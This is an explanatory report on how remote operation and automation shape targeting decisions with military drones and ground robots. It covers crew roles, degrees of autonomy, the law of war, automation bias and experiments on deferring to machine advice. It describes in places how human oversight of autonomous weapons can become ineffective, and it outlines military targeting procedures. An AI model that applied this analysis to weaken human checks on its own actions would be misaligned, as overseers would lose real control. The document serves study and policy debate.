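# How remote operation and automation change decisions in war with unmanned vehicles

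## Unmanned vehicles, their crews and the decisions they share

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft or ground vehicle with no person aboard. It may be steered remotely by a person or by its own software, and many military models combine the two. The largest are remotely piloted aircraft such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, which crews in the United States fly over distant war zones by satellite link. FPV ("first-person view") drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through a live camera view, and they often carry an explosive charge. Ground robots run on wheels or tracks, and some carry guns. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), people still steer most ground robots remotely and use them mainly for support: carrying supplies, evacuating the wounded, and laying and clearing mines.

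When one of these vehicles attacks, several people and some software may share the work, or one person may do nearly all of it.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a Reaper crew watching a road sees a truck that nobody had planned to attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides this kind of attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To "fix" the truck is to identify it and determine its position, and to "target" it is to decide whether to attack it, before anyone aims or strikes. Sensors follow the truck throughout, and if they lose it, the crew may have to identify it again.

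The decision can take the longest. Staff at the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to nearby people and buildings. They check the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may shoot) and a list of places nobody may strike. Then they seek approval.

Several people share the decisions in a Reaper mission. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* gives the basic crew as a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator. *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*, by the Air Force press writer Clausen, adds an intelligence coordinator who sits with them and a group of image analysts who watch the same video elsewhere. Any of these people may find a target. Identifying it is partly the sensor operator's job. MOS Roadmap's *1U0X1*, an unofficial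 copy of the job description, includes telling valid targets from invalid ones and making the first damage assessment. A parallel description, MOS Roadmap's *7314*, adds marking targets with a laser, which is part of aiming. Clausen, writing for the press office, claims that the analysts can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun, but gives no error rate.

For a strike that commanders have planned and approved in advance, the crew normally has the authority to fire. For an unplanned target, such as a truck, the crew may need clearance from a command post, or from a controller on the ground or in another aircraft. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists the people needed for a 24-hour patrol: ten pilots, ten sensor operators and ten mission coordinators at mission control, with another thirty people working on the video and twelve on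 signals intelligence. The process can be much shorter when an armed aircraft finds its own target. The Air Force notes that finding and identifying the target may then happen almost at once, and that the decision and the strike may follow without lengthy coordination.

The FPV crew is far smaller. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum, compares it with a mortar crew. For mortars, a qualified observer chooses the target, checks it against the rules and calls for fire, and the crew then fires. The pilot of a $400 drone does both jobs through goggles, on a flat and compressed image, and may have only seconds between sighting and impact. Some Ukrainian units have split the jobs again, with a reconnaissance drone operator reporting the target to a duty officer, who orders an FPV pilot to attack it. The article recommends this arrangement but concedes that it is the exception and that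 it breaks down when the pace rises or an unexpected target appears.

The image of a drone pilot working alone is a simplification. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a pilot who uses live data from reconnaissance drones and has a navigator's help. The navigator's duties in *FPV crew navigator*, a recruitment notice from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, include identifying targets and recording results. Crews may also have a "spotter", a term that can mislead. Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* gives the basic team as pilot, spotter and technician, which could suggest that the spotter watches the target with the pilot. But in the unit described in Euromaidan Press' *New “spotter” specialists join Ukraine’s drone combat teams after two-week training* (2025), the spotter fits the explosive to the drone before take-off.

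Aerial drones do much of the work of finding targets for armed ground robots. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) relays a report that a single Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun, the Droid TW 12.7, defended a road junction for 45 days in the summer of 2025. According to Defense Magazine's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Held Key Position Against Russian Assaults for 45 Days*, drones overhead detected Russian movement, and the operator received the information and then fired.

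On another model, the Zmiy Droid 12.7, one operator drives the vehicle and controls the gun. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence presents this as an advantage because it speeds up decisions. The article in The Cove treats the slower process as a safeguard, arguing that armies deliberately included observers and approvals because people under stress make mistakes when they are looking at poor images. Both views can be right, since a slow check can get soldiers under fire killed but can also stop an operator from shooting a civilian.

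The table shows who or what may do each step in typical arrangements.

| Step | Large remotely piloted aircraft | FPV drone | Armed ground robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensor operator, analysts or troops on the ground | Reconnaissance drone crew or the pilot | Crew of a drone overhead |
| Identify | Sensor operator and analysts | Pilot or navigator, sometimes with software that labels targets | Operator, sometimes with software that highlights enemy positions |
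| Decide | Commander or controller, or the crew under delegated authority | Duty officer in some units, otherwise the pilot | Operator |
| Aim | Sensor operator, with a laser | Pilot, or software on the final approach | Operator, or tracking software in the turret |
| Strike | Crew | Pilot, or software if the link fails | Operator |
| Assess | Sensor operator first, then intelligence staff | Navigator, or the crew of a second drone | Operator, with video from overhead |

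### Which steps the software does

In remote operation, a person steers the vehicle or aims its weapon from a distance over a data link. The link is the weak point. RAND explains that an enemy can jam radio, and that a fibre-optic cable can't be jammed but can snap and limits how far the vehicle can go. Under supervisory control, a person sets the goal, such as a route or an area to watch, and intervenes when necessary, while software handles the moment-to-moment steering.

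Target recognition and terminal guidance are the two narrower functions that matter most for attacks. Target recognition software labels objects in sensor images as possible targets. Terminal guidance software steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has selected, so the attack can continue even if the drone loses its link to the operator.

A vehicle can have one autonomous function and lack the others. According to Army Recognition, software on the Droid TW 12.7 stabilises the gun, tracks a target that someone has designated and calculates the aim, and the human operator then decides whether to open fire. Because a single attack can combine automated aiming with a human decision to fire, the word "autonomous" is better applied to individual functions than to the whole vehicle.

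The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a fictional case in which a pilot several kilometres behind the front has to stop armoured personnel carriers with an FPV drone that can track and engage targets by itself. She keeps that mode off while she flies over her own troops, because the software cannot tell friend from foe when both armies use similar vehicles. Near the enemy, she learns that another pilot has just lost the link to a drone on its final approach. She switches the mode on, confirms a carrier as the target and flies towards it. Her video cuts out several hundred metres from the carrier. A teammate watching through another aircraft tells her that the carrier is permanently immobilised.

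The agency's working group describes a drone of this sort as having "(full) autonomy". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses a stricter test. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. This definition covers even a crude weapon like a landmine, because the victim sets it off, but excludes a weapon that only locks on to a target a person has already picked.

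The working group asks whether the invented drone's software, if it loses the carrier in the dust, looks for the same vehicle or for another one. If it may pick another, it is selecting targets, and the drone becomes an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense, even though its airframe, camera and charge are unchanged.

Another set of labels describes the person's power over the attack, and an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks without waiting for approval but a person can stop it, as with some interceptors that shoot down incoming drones. With a human out of the loop, no person approves or stops the attack. The labels fit the invented pilot badly because she approved the attack, which puts her in the loop, but could not have called it off once the link failed.

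Decision-support systems, which recommend an identification or action for a person to accept or reject, may operate away from the vehicles and serve a whole headquarters, as the American Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Avengers do. The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week.

### How the person at the controls can go wrong

Situation awareness is knowing what is present, what it means and what will probably happen next. The pilot's goggles show her the carriers but block her view of the sky above her, where enemy drones hunt for pilots, so her teammate watches it. When the video fails, she no longer knows what is happening at the target either.

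Workload is the demand that tasks place on an operator. Researchers often measure it as the share of time the operator is busy, and it limits fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can control at once. The European Defence Agency working group expects automation to reduce workload in some ways and increase it in others. Software takes over the hardest part of the flying, but after a lost link the pilot has to work out whether the drone is still heading for the target and why the connection failed. Colleagues up and down the chain of command want to know the same things.

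Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice, as when a pilot attacks a tractor that the tracking software has marked as an armoured carrier. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which the operator misses something the system did not flag, such as an ambulance parked beside a real carrier.

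Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting automated advice that is more reliable than one's own judgment. A pilot who has once seen the tracker lose a vehicle in dust may fly every later attack by hand, even if the software hits more often than she does. Trainers want calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches how accurate the system is in the conditions at hand. Accounting for those conditions is the difficult part, because a tracker that works well on a clear road may do badly in a dust cloud, and a new software version may behave differently from the one the pilot trained on.

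If the operator hits a friendly vehicle, her own mistake is only one possible cause. The screen may not have shown clearly which mode was active. Her training may not have covered dusty conditions, or her unit may have sent her out with a version of the system that nobody had tested near friendly troops. Engineers call the people, machines, procedures and organisation together a sociotechnical system, because failures often come from how these parts interact.

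### What the law requires of the decision

The ICRC's casebook sets out three duties that the law of war, or international humanitarian law, imposes on anyone who attacks, whatever the weapon. One, distinction, allows attackers to direct force only at combatants and other fighters, civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Civilians lose protection only while they take part, and nobody may attack soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Another, proportionality, applies even when the target is lawful, and forbids incidental harm to civilians and their property that is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects.

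The third duty, precautions in attack, is to take every feasible measure to spare civilians. Quéguiner takes Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, as its primary source. The article requires "constant care", and those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which is difficult with a drone that nobody can recall.

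Distinction applies mainly to identifying targets, proportionality mainly to the decision to attack, and precautions to the whole attack. Software can help most where a target's legal status is stable, as with a warship, which is a military objective by its nature. Status is less stable for a pickup truck, which becomes a military objective only through its use, or for a man with a rifle, who stops being a lawful target when he puts it down and surrenders. The ICRC concludes that humans must judge the lawfulness of every attack and cannot delegate that judgment to a machine process. How much understanding and influence those humans need is disputed, under both the standard of "meaningful human control" and the wording of US Directive 3000.09.

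### Where the evidence comes from

Experiments isolate causes better than any other kind of evidence. Researchers can show two groups the same images, give only one group bad advice from a machine, and attribute the difference in errors to that advice. But the volunteers are not under fire, and their mistakes don't kill anyone.

Official investigations examine decisions with real stakes, and investigators can question the crew and replay the recordings of a strike that killed people. But these investigations take place because something went wrong, so on their own they cannot establish how often crews fail. A report can show in detail how a crew mistook a family for fighters without showing how often other crews, with the same equipment and the same doubts, judged correctly.

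Reports from a war in progress are harder to assess, since the people who know most often have a weapon or a reputation to promote. For example, Defense Magazine writes that the robot at the road junction reportedly disrupted every attempted breakthrough without any Ukrainian loss of life. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, cites the unit's own commander, "Makar", who says the operator sent the robot forward each morning for a day's shift, which is less than the unbroken six-week stand that headlines suggest. The Cipher Brief dates what looks like the same episode to late 2025 instead of the summer, and describes more than one robot. A remotely operated machine gun plausibly fought at that junction for some weeks, but confirming that it stopped every attack would require Russian records.

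## Theories of why people err when they supervise machines

Most theory about supervising machines comes from chemical plants, cockpits and nuclear power stations. Much of it applies to unmanned vehicles, because watching software fly, search or aim is similar to watching software run a plant. One large difference is that operators in war face an enemy who may try to fool the software.

### Bainbridge's ironies

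*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with an engineer who thinks human operators are unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. The engineer automates every task he knows how to automate and leaves the rest, which are often rare and difficult, to the operator. The operator also gets the new task of watching the machine in case it goes wrong.

When an automated process goes wrong, the operator has to take over, and Bainbridge argues that automation will have made her worse at controlling it. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with very few actions, and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. This physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. She also takes over when something has probably broken and the job needs more skill than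 usual.

Knowledge fades too, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge mentions a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of operators who had once run them manually, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills. The same could happen with FPV pilots. A pilot who learned to fly by hand before her unit had terminal guidance can finish an attack without it, but a recruit who has always had it may not be able to.

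Even a skilled operator needs time to catch up with events. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly lacks that understanding. Bainbridge sees no useful role for a person in failures that unfold within a few seconds. She argues that the automatic response must be reliable, and that if engineers can't make it so and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

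Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance, says that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A more serious problem is that a person can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it decides faster than she does and takes more into account. Bainbridge calls supervising such a computer an "impossible task", because the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and the plant's managers may have installed it precisely because human judgment wasn't good enough.

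Bainbridge's remedies include some hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of hiding a growing fault. These remedies are expensive, and operators of the most successful automatic systems may need the most training because they get so little practice at work. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that training, procedures and better design can, like automation, enlarge the problems they are meant to solve.

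Automation may still do more good than harm. Bainbridge cites a pair of results in which people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had many other tasks. An FPV pilot with failing video and enemy drones overhead is in a situation more like the simulator. Terminal guidance may well improve her results in the short term, even if it weakens her flying skills over a year.

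### Which part of the strike the software does

How much these problems affect a drone depends on which jobs its software does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four jobs: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system gets a separate grade for each job. Applied to drone strikes, the scheme gives roughly these grades.

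| Function | FPV drone flown by hand | FPV drone with target recognition and terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon that hunts for radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Low: pilot flies the search and watches the video | Medium: pilot flies the search, software scans the video | High: weapon searches an area by itself |
| Analyse it | Low: pilot identifies the object | High: software labels likely targets | High: software matches signals to its criteria |
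| Decide | Low: pilot chooses the target | Low: pilot chooses the target | High: weapon attacks what matches |
| Act | Low: pilot steers to impact | High: software steers the final approach | High: software steers to impact |

Automating the analysis affects the second pilot's judgment more than automating the flying does, because she chooses among objects that software has already picked out and labelled, and she may never look closely at anything it passed over. If her drone had terminal guidance but no target recognition, she would have had to find and identify the vehicle herself before the drone took over the steering. A policy based only on who makes the decision would treat the first two pilots alike, because they have the same formal authority.

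Parasuraman and colleagues meant the scheme to help designers compare options, first by their effects on workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by reliability and the consequences of errors. It may be a poor guide to what operators do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe behaviour in complex systems, and that researchers should study the problems of real operating environments instead of constrained, artificial tasks. Battlefields are very different from laboratories and control rooms, so it is safer to use the grades to describe a machine than to predict its operator's mistakes.

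### How operators lose track

Endsley, who studies situation awareness, and a co-author automated a navigation task with an expert system (software that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge) and studied what happened when it failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Operators' level of control over the task was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

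Several things could explain the loss, including complacency, wandering attention and poorer feedback from the controls. Endsley's results pointed most strongly to a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who works out a route has to think about where she is, but someone who reads it off a screen can follow it without building the same mental picture. Bainbridge had similarly guessed that if a screen presents information so well that the operator doesn't need to think about it, she may remember less of it.

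Endsley calls this the "out-of-the-loop" performance problem. Weapons policy uses the same phrase differently, for an attack that nobody can approve or stop. In Endsley's sense, an operator can be out of the loop even while she presses the approval button, if she has stopped following the situation closely enough to use her authority well.

One remedy is to give people real work to do. A design standard of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, requires that users have an active role with meaningful tasks at any level of automation, on the ground that they can't stay aware passively. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores intermediate mixtures of human and computer control for the same purpose. These tasks take up the operator's time, so an army that buys automation to let one soldier run more vehicles will be reluctant to give work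 back to that soldier.

### What a human check adds

Keeping the operator alert isn't enough if all her information comes from the machine. An example with invented numbers can show how useful her check is.

Suppose target-recognition software scans 1,000 objects, 20 of which are real targets. Its sensitivity is 95%, so it flags 19 of the targets. Its specificity is also 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 objects, producing 49 false alerts. Only 19 of its 68 alerts, or 28%, are right. Most alerts are wrong even though the software classifies 95% of all objects correctly, because non-targets outnumber targets 49 to one. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were targets, 83% of the alerts would be right.

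In this example, a human reviewer then approves or rejects every alert. Judging on her own, she approves 90% of the true alerts and rejects 80% of the false ones.

| Reviewer | Real targets approved | Non-targets approved | Approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; every alert goes through | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Judges every alert independently | 17.1 | 9.8 | 64% |
| Accepts the machine's word half the time, otherwise judges independently | 18.1 | 29.4 | 38% |
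| Judges every alert, but rejects only 40% of the false ones because the same images fool her | 17.1 | 29.4 | 37% |

The independent reviewer removes about 39 of the 49 mistakes but also rejects about two real targets. She can't do anything about the twentieth target, which the software never flagged. If she defers to the software half the time, she loses half of that benefit. Parasuraman and Riley call such over-reliance "misuse" of automation, and write that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict who will rely on a machine and when. The "half the time" in the table is an assumption, and only experiments can supply a real rate.

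The last row is easier to overlook because this reviewer studies every image and doesn't simply defer to the software. But a tractor under a camouflage net looks like an armoured vehicle to her for the same reasons it did to the software, so she approves as many non-targets as the reviewer who defers. A human check adds safety only to the extent that the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's, meaning that, for a given kind of object, a mistake by the machine doesn't make a mistake by the reviewer more likely. The same is true of adding reviewers. A second independent reviewer with the same error rates would cut wrong approvals from about ten to two, but one who watches the same video and has already heard the first reviewer's verdict may remove hardly any.

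Evidence that the machine or the planners didn't have helps people catch errors. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) recounts a case from the Kosovo war in April 1999, when an American crew was steering a missile by video towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had no better picture than the system, but he knew enough about war to think that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Both cases are famous successes, so they don't show how often an operator overrules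 a machine that was right.

### How much of the outcome the human determines

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, put a number on the human's share. They mean causal responsibility, the human's actual influence on what happens, and leave moral blame aside. Their measure uses entropy, which is uncertainty expressed in bits: a certain outcome has an entropy of 0 and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. If Y is the machine's label for an object and Z is whether the system attacks it, then

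Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty, before anyone knows the label, about whether an attack will happen. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. The human's share is 0 if the label removes all of this uncertainty, and 1 if it gives no information about what she will do.

The formula gives 37% for the invented reviewer above when she judges every alert independently, 22% when she defers half the time, and 0% when she approves everything.

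Douer and Meyer apply it to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and needs some human involvement before or during an attack. They score how well the human and the machine can each tell the two classes apart, measured as the distance between the average target and the average non-target in standard deviations. On that scale, the software in the example scores about 3.3 and the independent reviewer about 2.1. The human's share falls below 20% when the machine's score is more than double hers, and is very close to zero when it is more than triple. When the machine's score is less than a third of hers, she determines almost everything. Her share is 40% to 60% when the two are equally good, and 60% to 80% when they are equally poor, because a weak machine gives her little reason to change her mind.

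Douer and Meyer assume a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is and has her own separate source of evidence, so the low figures don't come from laziness or bias. Such an operator should nearly always follow a machine with much better information than she has. Improving the machine can therefore remove the human check's influence even though the rules still require the check. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

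However, an operator has reason to overrule even an excellent machine if her threshold for attacking is very different from the one its designers chose, for example because she considers killing a civilian much worse than they did. When the machine is three times as sensitive as she is and the thresholds differ more than tenfold, her share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

The model does not account for time, so it can give the same result for a human in the loop and a human on the loop. In combat the two can differ a great deal, because a slow operator delays an attack that needs her approval but lets through one that goes ahead unless she stops it.

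A high share isn't always good either. A reviewer who decided each of the 68 alerts by coin toss would score 32%, well above the one who defers half the time, though her approvals would be no more accurate than the machine's alerts. Because the measure is an average, an operator who vetoes one attack in ten thousand scores close to zero, even if that attack would have hit a church. An army can use the formula to find checks that have no effect, but not to judge whether a rare veto is worth having.

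### Failures that outrun the supervisor

Scharre, then an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues for keeping the veto. He grants that an autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than a person, but he worries about how much damage one fault can do before anyone corrects it.

He compares weapons that attack radars, assuming they all use the same seeker with the same flaw, which may cause them to mistake a friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar. A homing missile fired at a known radar flies for about four and a half minutes and can hit one wrong target. A loitering munition can also attack only once, but it searches for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target. A reusable drone that needs its controller's approval before each attack may also hit a wrong target, but the controller can then refuse to approve the next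 attack. A reusable drone that doesn't need approval could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

A flaw in one drone's software is probably in every drone of that type. Human operators make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same one in the same way. The independence condition can fail for people as well, though. If thousands of operators rely on one recogniser and usually accept its labels, they will usually repeat its mistakes.

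Testing can find many flaws beforehand, but Scharre thinks it won't find them all. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal-accident theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable over a long enough time in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that a failure in one part passes quickly to the next, leaving people little time to step in.

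The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal indirectly shut down two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Another valve then stuck open, and its light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators had the authority to intervene throughout, but they didn't know what was wrong. They needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

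Rare failures also add up. A one-in-10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft would produce about 100 such attacks in a million encounters. Scharre draws the point from the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 despite human supervision, but he credits the crews with stopping the failures from spreading.

War adds an opponent who is looking for weaknesses and whose own software may react to yours. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% in minutes and trading algorithms at least worsened the fall. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices drop too fast. No equivalent authority can halt a war, so Scharre wants the human operator to be the circuit breaker, approving one attack at a time so that a failure in one doesn't carry straight over into the next.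 That works only if the operator has time to understand what has happened. He concedes that control may be an illusion for a supervisor who can only interrupt attacks already under way at machine speed.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more hopeful. They point to organisations that run dangerous systems for years with few accidents by training intensively, watching constantly for what might fail, and learning from near misses. Scharre himself gives the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, as a strong example. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After losing the *Thresher* in 1963, it set up SUBSAFE to control design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

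The before-and-after comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect, because the earlier period includes some very primitive submarines. Still, the record suggests that organisations can do a good deal to prevent accidents in complex machines. Scharre doubts that other forces could copy this success. The submarine service is a small and unusual community, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. He thinks it would be effectively impossible to hold every autonomous weapon, in every service and many countries, to the same standard. Cheap drones make this harder still, because a navy can inspect a submarine for months before it sails, while a unit at the front may get a new batch of drones with new software and have to fly them the same week.

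## Experiments on following machine advice about targets

The reviewer in the invented false-alert example accepted the software's output half the time. Published figures for how often real people defer to a machine range from 3.9% to 67%, and much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted.

The experiments on identifying targets share a basic design. A participant makes a judgment alone, receives advice, and can then change her answer, which researchers call switching. The researchers control whether the advice is right, so they know when a switch was a mistake.

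### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission with 558 people, 135 of them undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. The researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not avoid harm by never firing.

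In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each one marking enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot, which had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, then agreed or disagreed with them. It agreed in half the trials, regardless of the correct answer. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

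In the laboratory, participants' first identifications were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed 58.3% of their identifications, and accuracy in those trials fell to 53.8%. Online, participants changed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Participants made firing decisions that went against their first identifications at similar rates, 61.9% in the laboratory and 66.7% online.

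Because there were only two possible answers, a robot that disagreed could be right only if the participant was wrong. A laboratory participant who always ignored it would have stayed at about 72% accuracy, and one who always obeyed it would have dropped to about 28%. The losses apply only to the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, participants almost never changed their answers, so accuracy over the whole mission fell by about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

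Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and point out that the robot had warned everyone that it could be wrong. But the participants had little chance to find out how bad its advice was, because nobody told them whether their answers were correct. A partner who was right 80% of the time would have disagreed with the laboratory participants on four or five of the 12 trials. The robot disagreed on six, and the participants could not have noticed the difference. It is also reasonable to defer to a partner who seems competent when your own memory is shaky. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than they were, and people who switched had been less confident in their first answer than people who kept it (49 against 66 on a 100-point scale in the laboratory).

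The experiment is best read as a test of how people treat a machine with no track record when they can't check its advice. A drone unit flying with new software is in the same position.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. Online, participants changed 67.9% of their identifications in response to an animated humanoid and 65.1% in response to a plain device that gave its verdicts in a text box, so the result probably isn't limited to robots with faces. Participants were somewhat less likely to change an identification of "ally" than one of "enemy", which is safer for civilians than the reverse.

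Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and say future samples should include people with relevant expertise. They also didn't compare the machine's advice with a human's, so their results can't distinguish trust in machines from a general willingness to accept a second opinion.

### The curve linking AI knowledge to reliance

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) included a human adviser in their experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used a set of identifying features to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

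After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten test rounds. The easier rounds partly hid the features and allowed ten seconds to answer, while the harder ones hid them entirely and allowed seven. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and participants read that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was correct or incorrect at random. In some rounds, participants got no advice and no chance to switch.

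Across all rounds with advice, people changed their answer 23% of the time. They switched most often for the human adviser when they read that the adviser was thoroughly tested, but more often for the AI when they read that it was still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how people's reliance on AI changes with what they know about it. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, that people who know a little would trust it too much because they feel they understand it but can't yet see its limits, and that experts would trust it about as much as it deserves. To test this, they built an index of AI background from quiz questions, familiarity with the subject, and experience with programming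 and AI products. The probability of switching answers on an AI's advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25%, and then fell to 16% at the top.

The curve comes from a statistical model in which the index B affects the log-odds of switching through two terms:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289 B − 1.547 B²

With the other variables held fixed, the published coefficients put the peak at B = 0.42. The average respondent scored 0.23, and about three-quarters scored below 0.31. The curve falls to 16% only at B = 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%, so the 16% is an extrapolation rather than a rate Horowitz and Kahn observed among experts. The unadjusted averages also rise and then fall, with a peak near the average score, which supports the curve's general shape. The high end of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 of the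 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

A low switching rate doesn't necessarily show good judgment, because a person who rejects all advice never switches and misses every correction. Horowitz and Kahn measure judgment more directly in an appendix by counting only the switches that turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of these switches that corrected an error rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. The theory predicts this rise, but people chose how much to learn about AI, and those who learned more may differ in other ways.

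Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main comparison uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

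| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted model of wrong-advice rounds only | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The rates in the last row are about twice as high because they count only the rounds in which the advice was wrong. The public followed wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds, or 9.0%, but the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. Dividing 143 by roughly 800 gives 18%, and the same step raises the cadets' rate from 3.9% to about 8%. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background, which changes the figures only slightly. The last row's rates, 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, are more useful to an army that wants to know what happens when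 its software makes a mistake.

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem, because Kahn and colleagues count a rejection whenever a participant did not switch answers after correct advice. Correct advice came up in about half the rounds, so a rejection rate of 45% of all rounds means that participants kept their answers in roughly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. In many of those rounds, the participant can't have rejected anything, because she had already given the right answer and the adviser agreed with her. The number of rounds is about what the design would produce if the researchers had counted agreements as well as disagreements.

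This undermines the paper's conclusions that cadets are as averse to algorithms as civilians and that aversion is far more common than automation bias. Both may be true, but these counts can't establish either. Measuring aversion better matters because rejecting good advice can also kill people. The crew of the USS Vincennes, for example, shot down an airliner that their combat system had correctly identified.

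The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is better supported, though its cause is less clear. It is statistically significant with and without the adjustments, and the 95% confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public) don't overlap.

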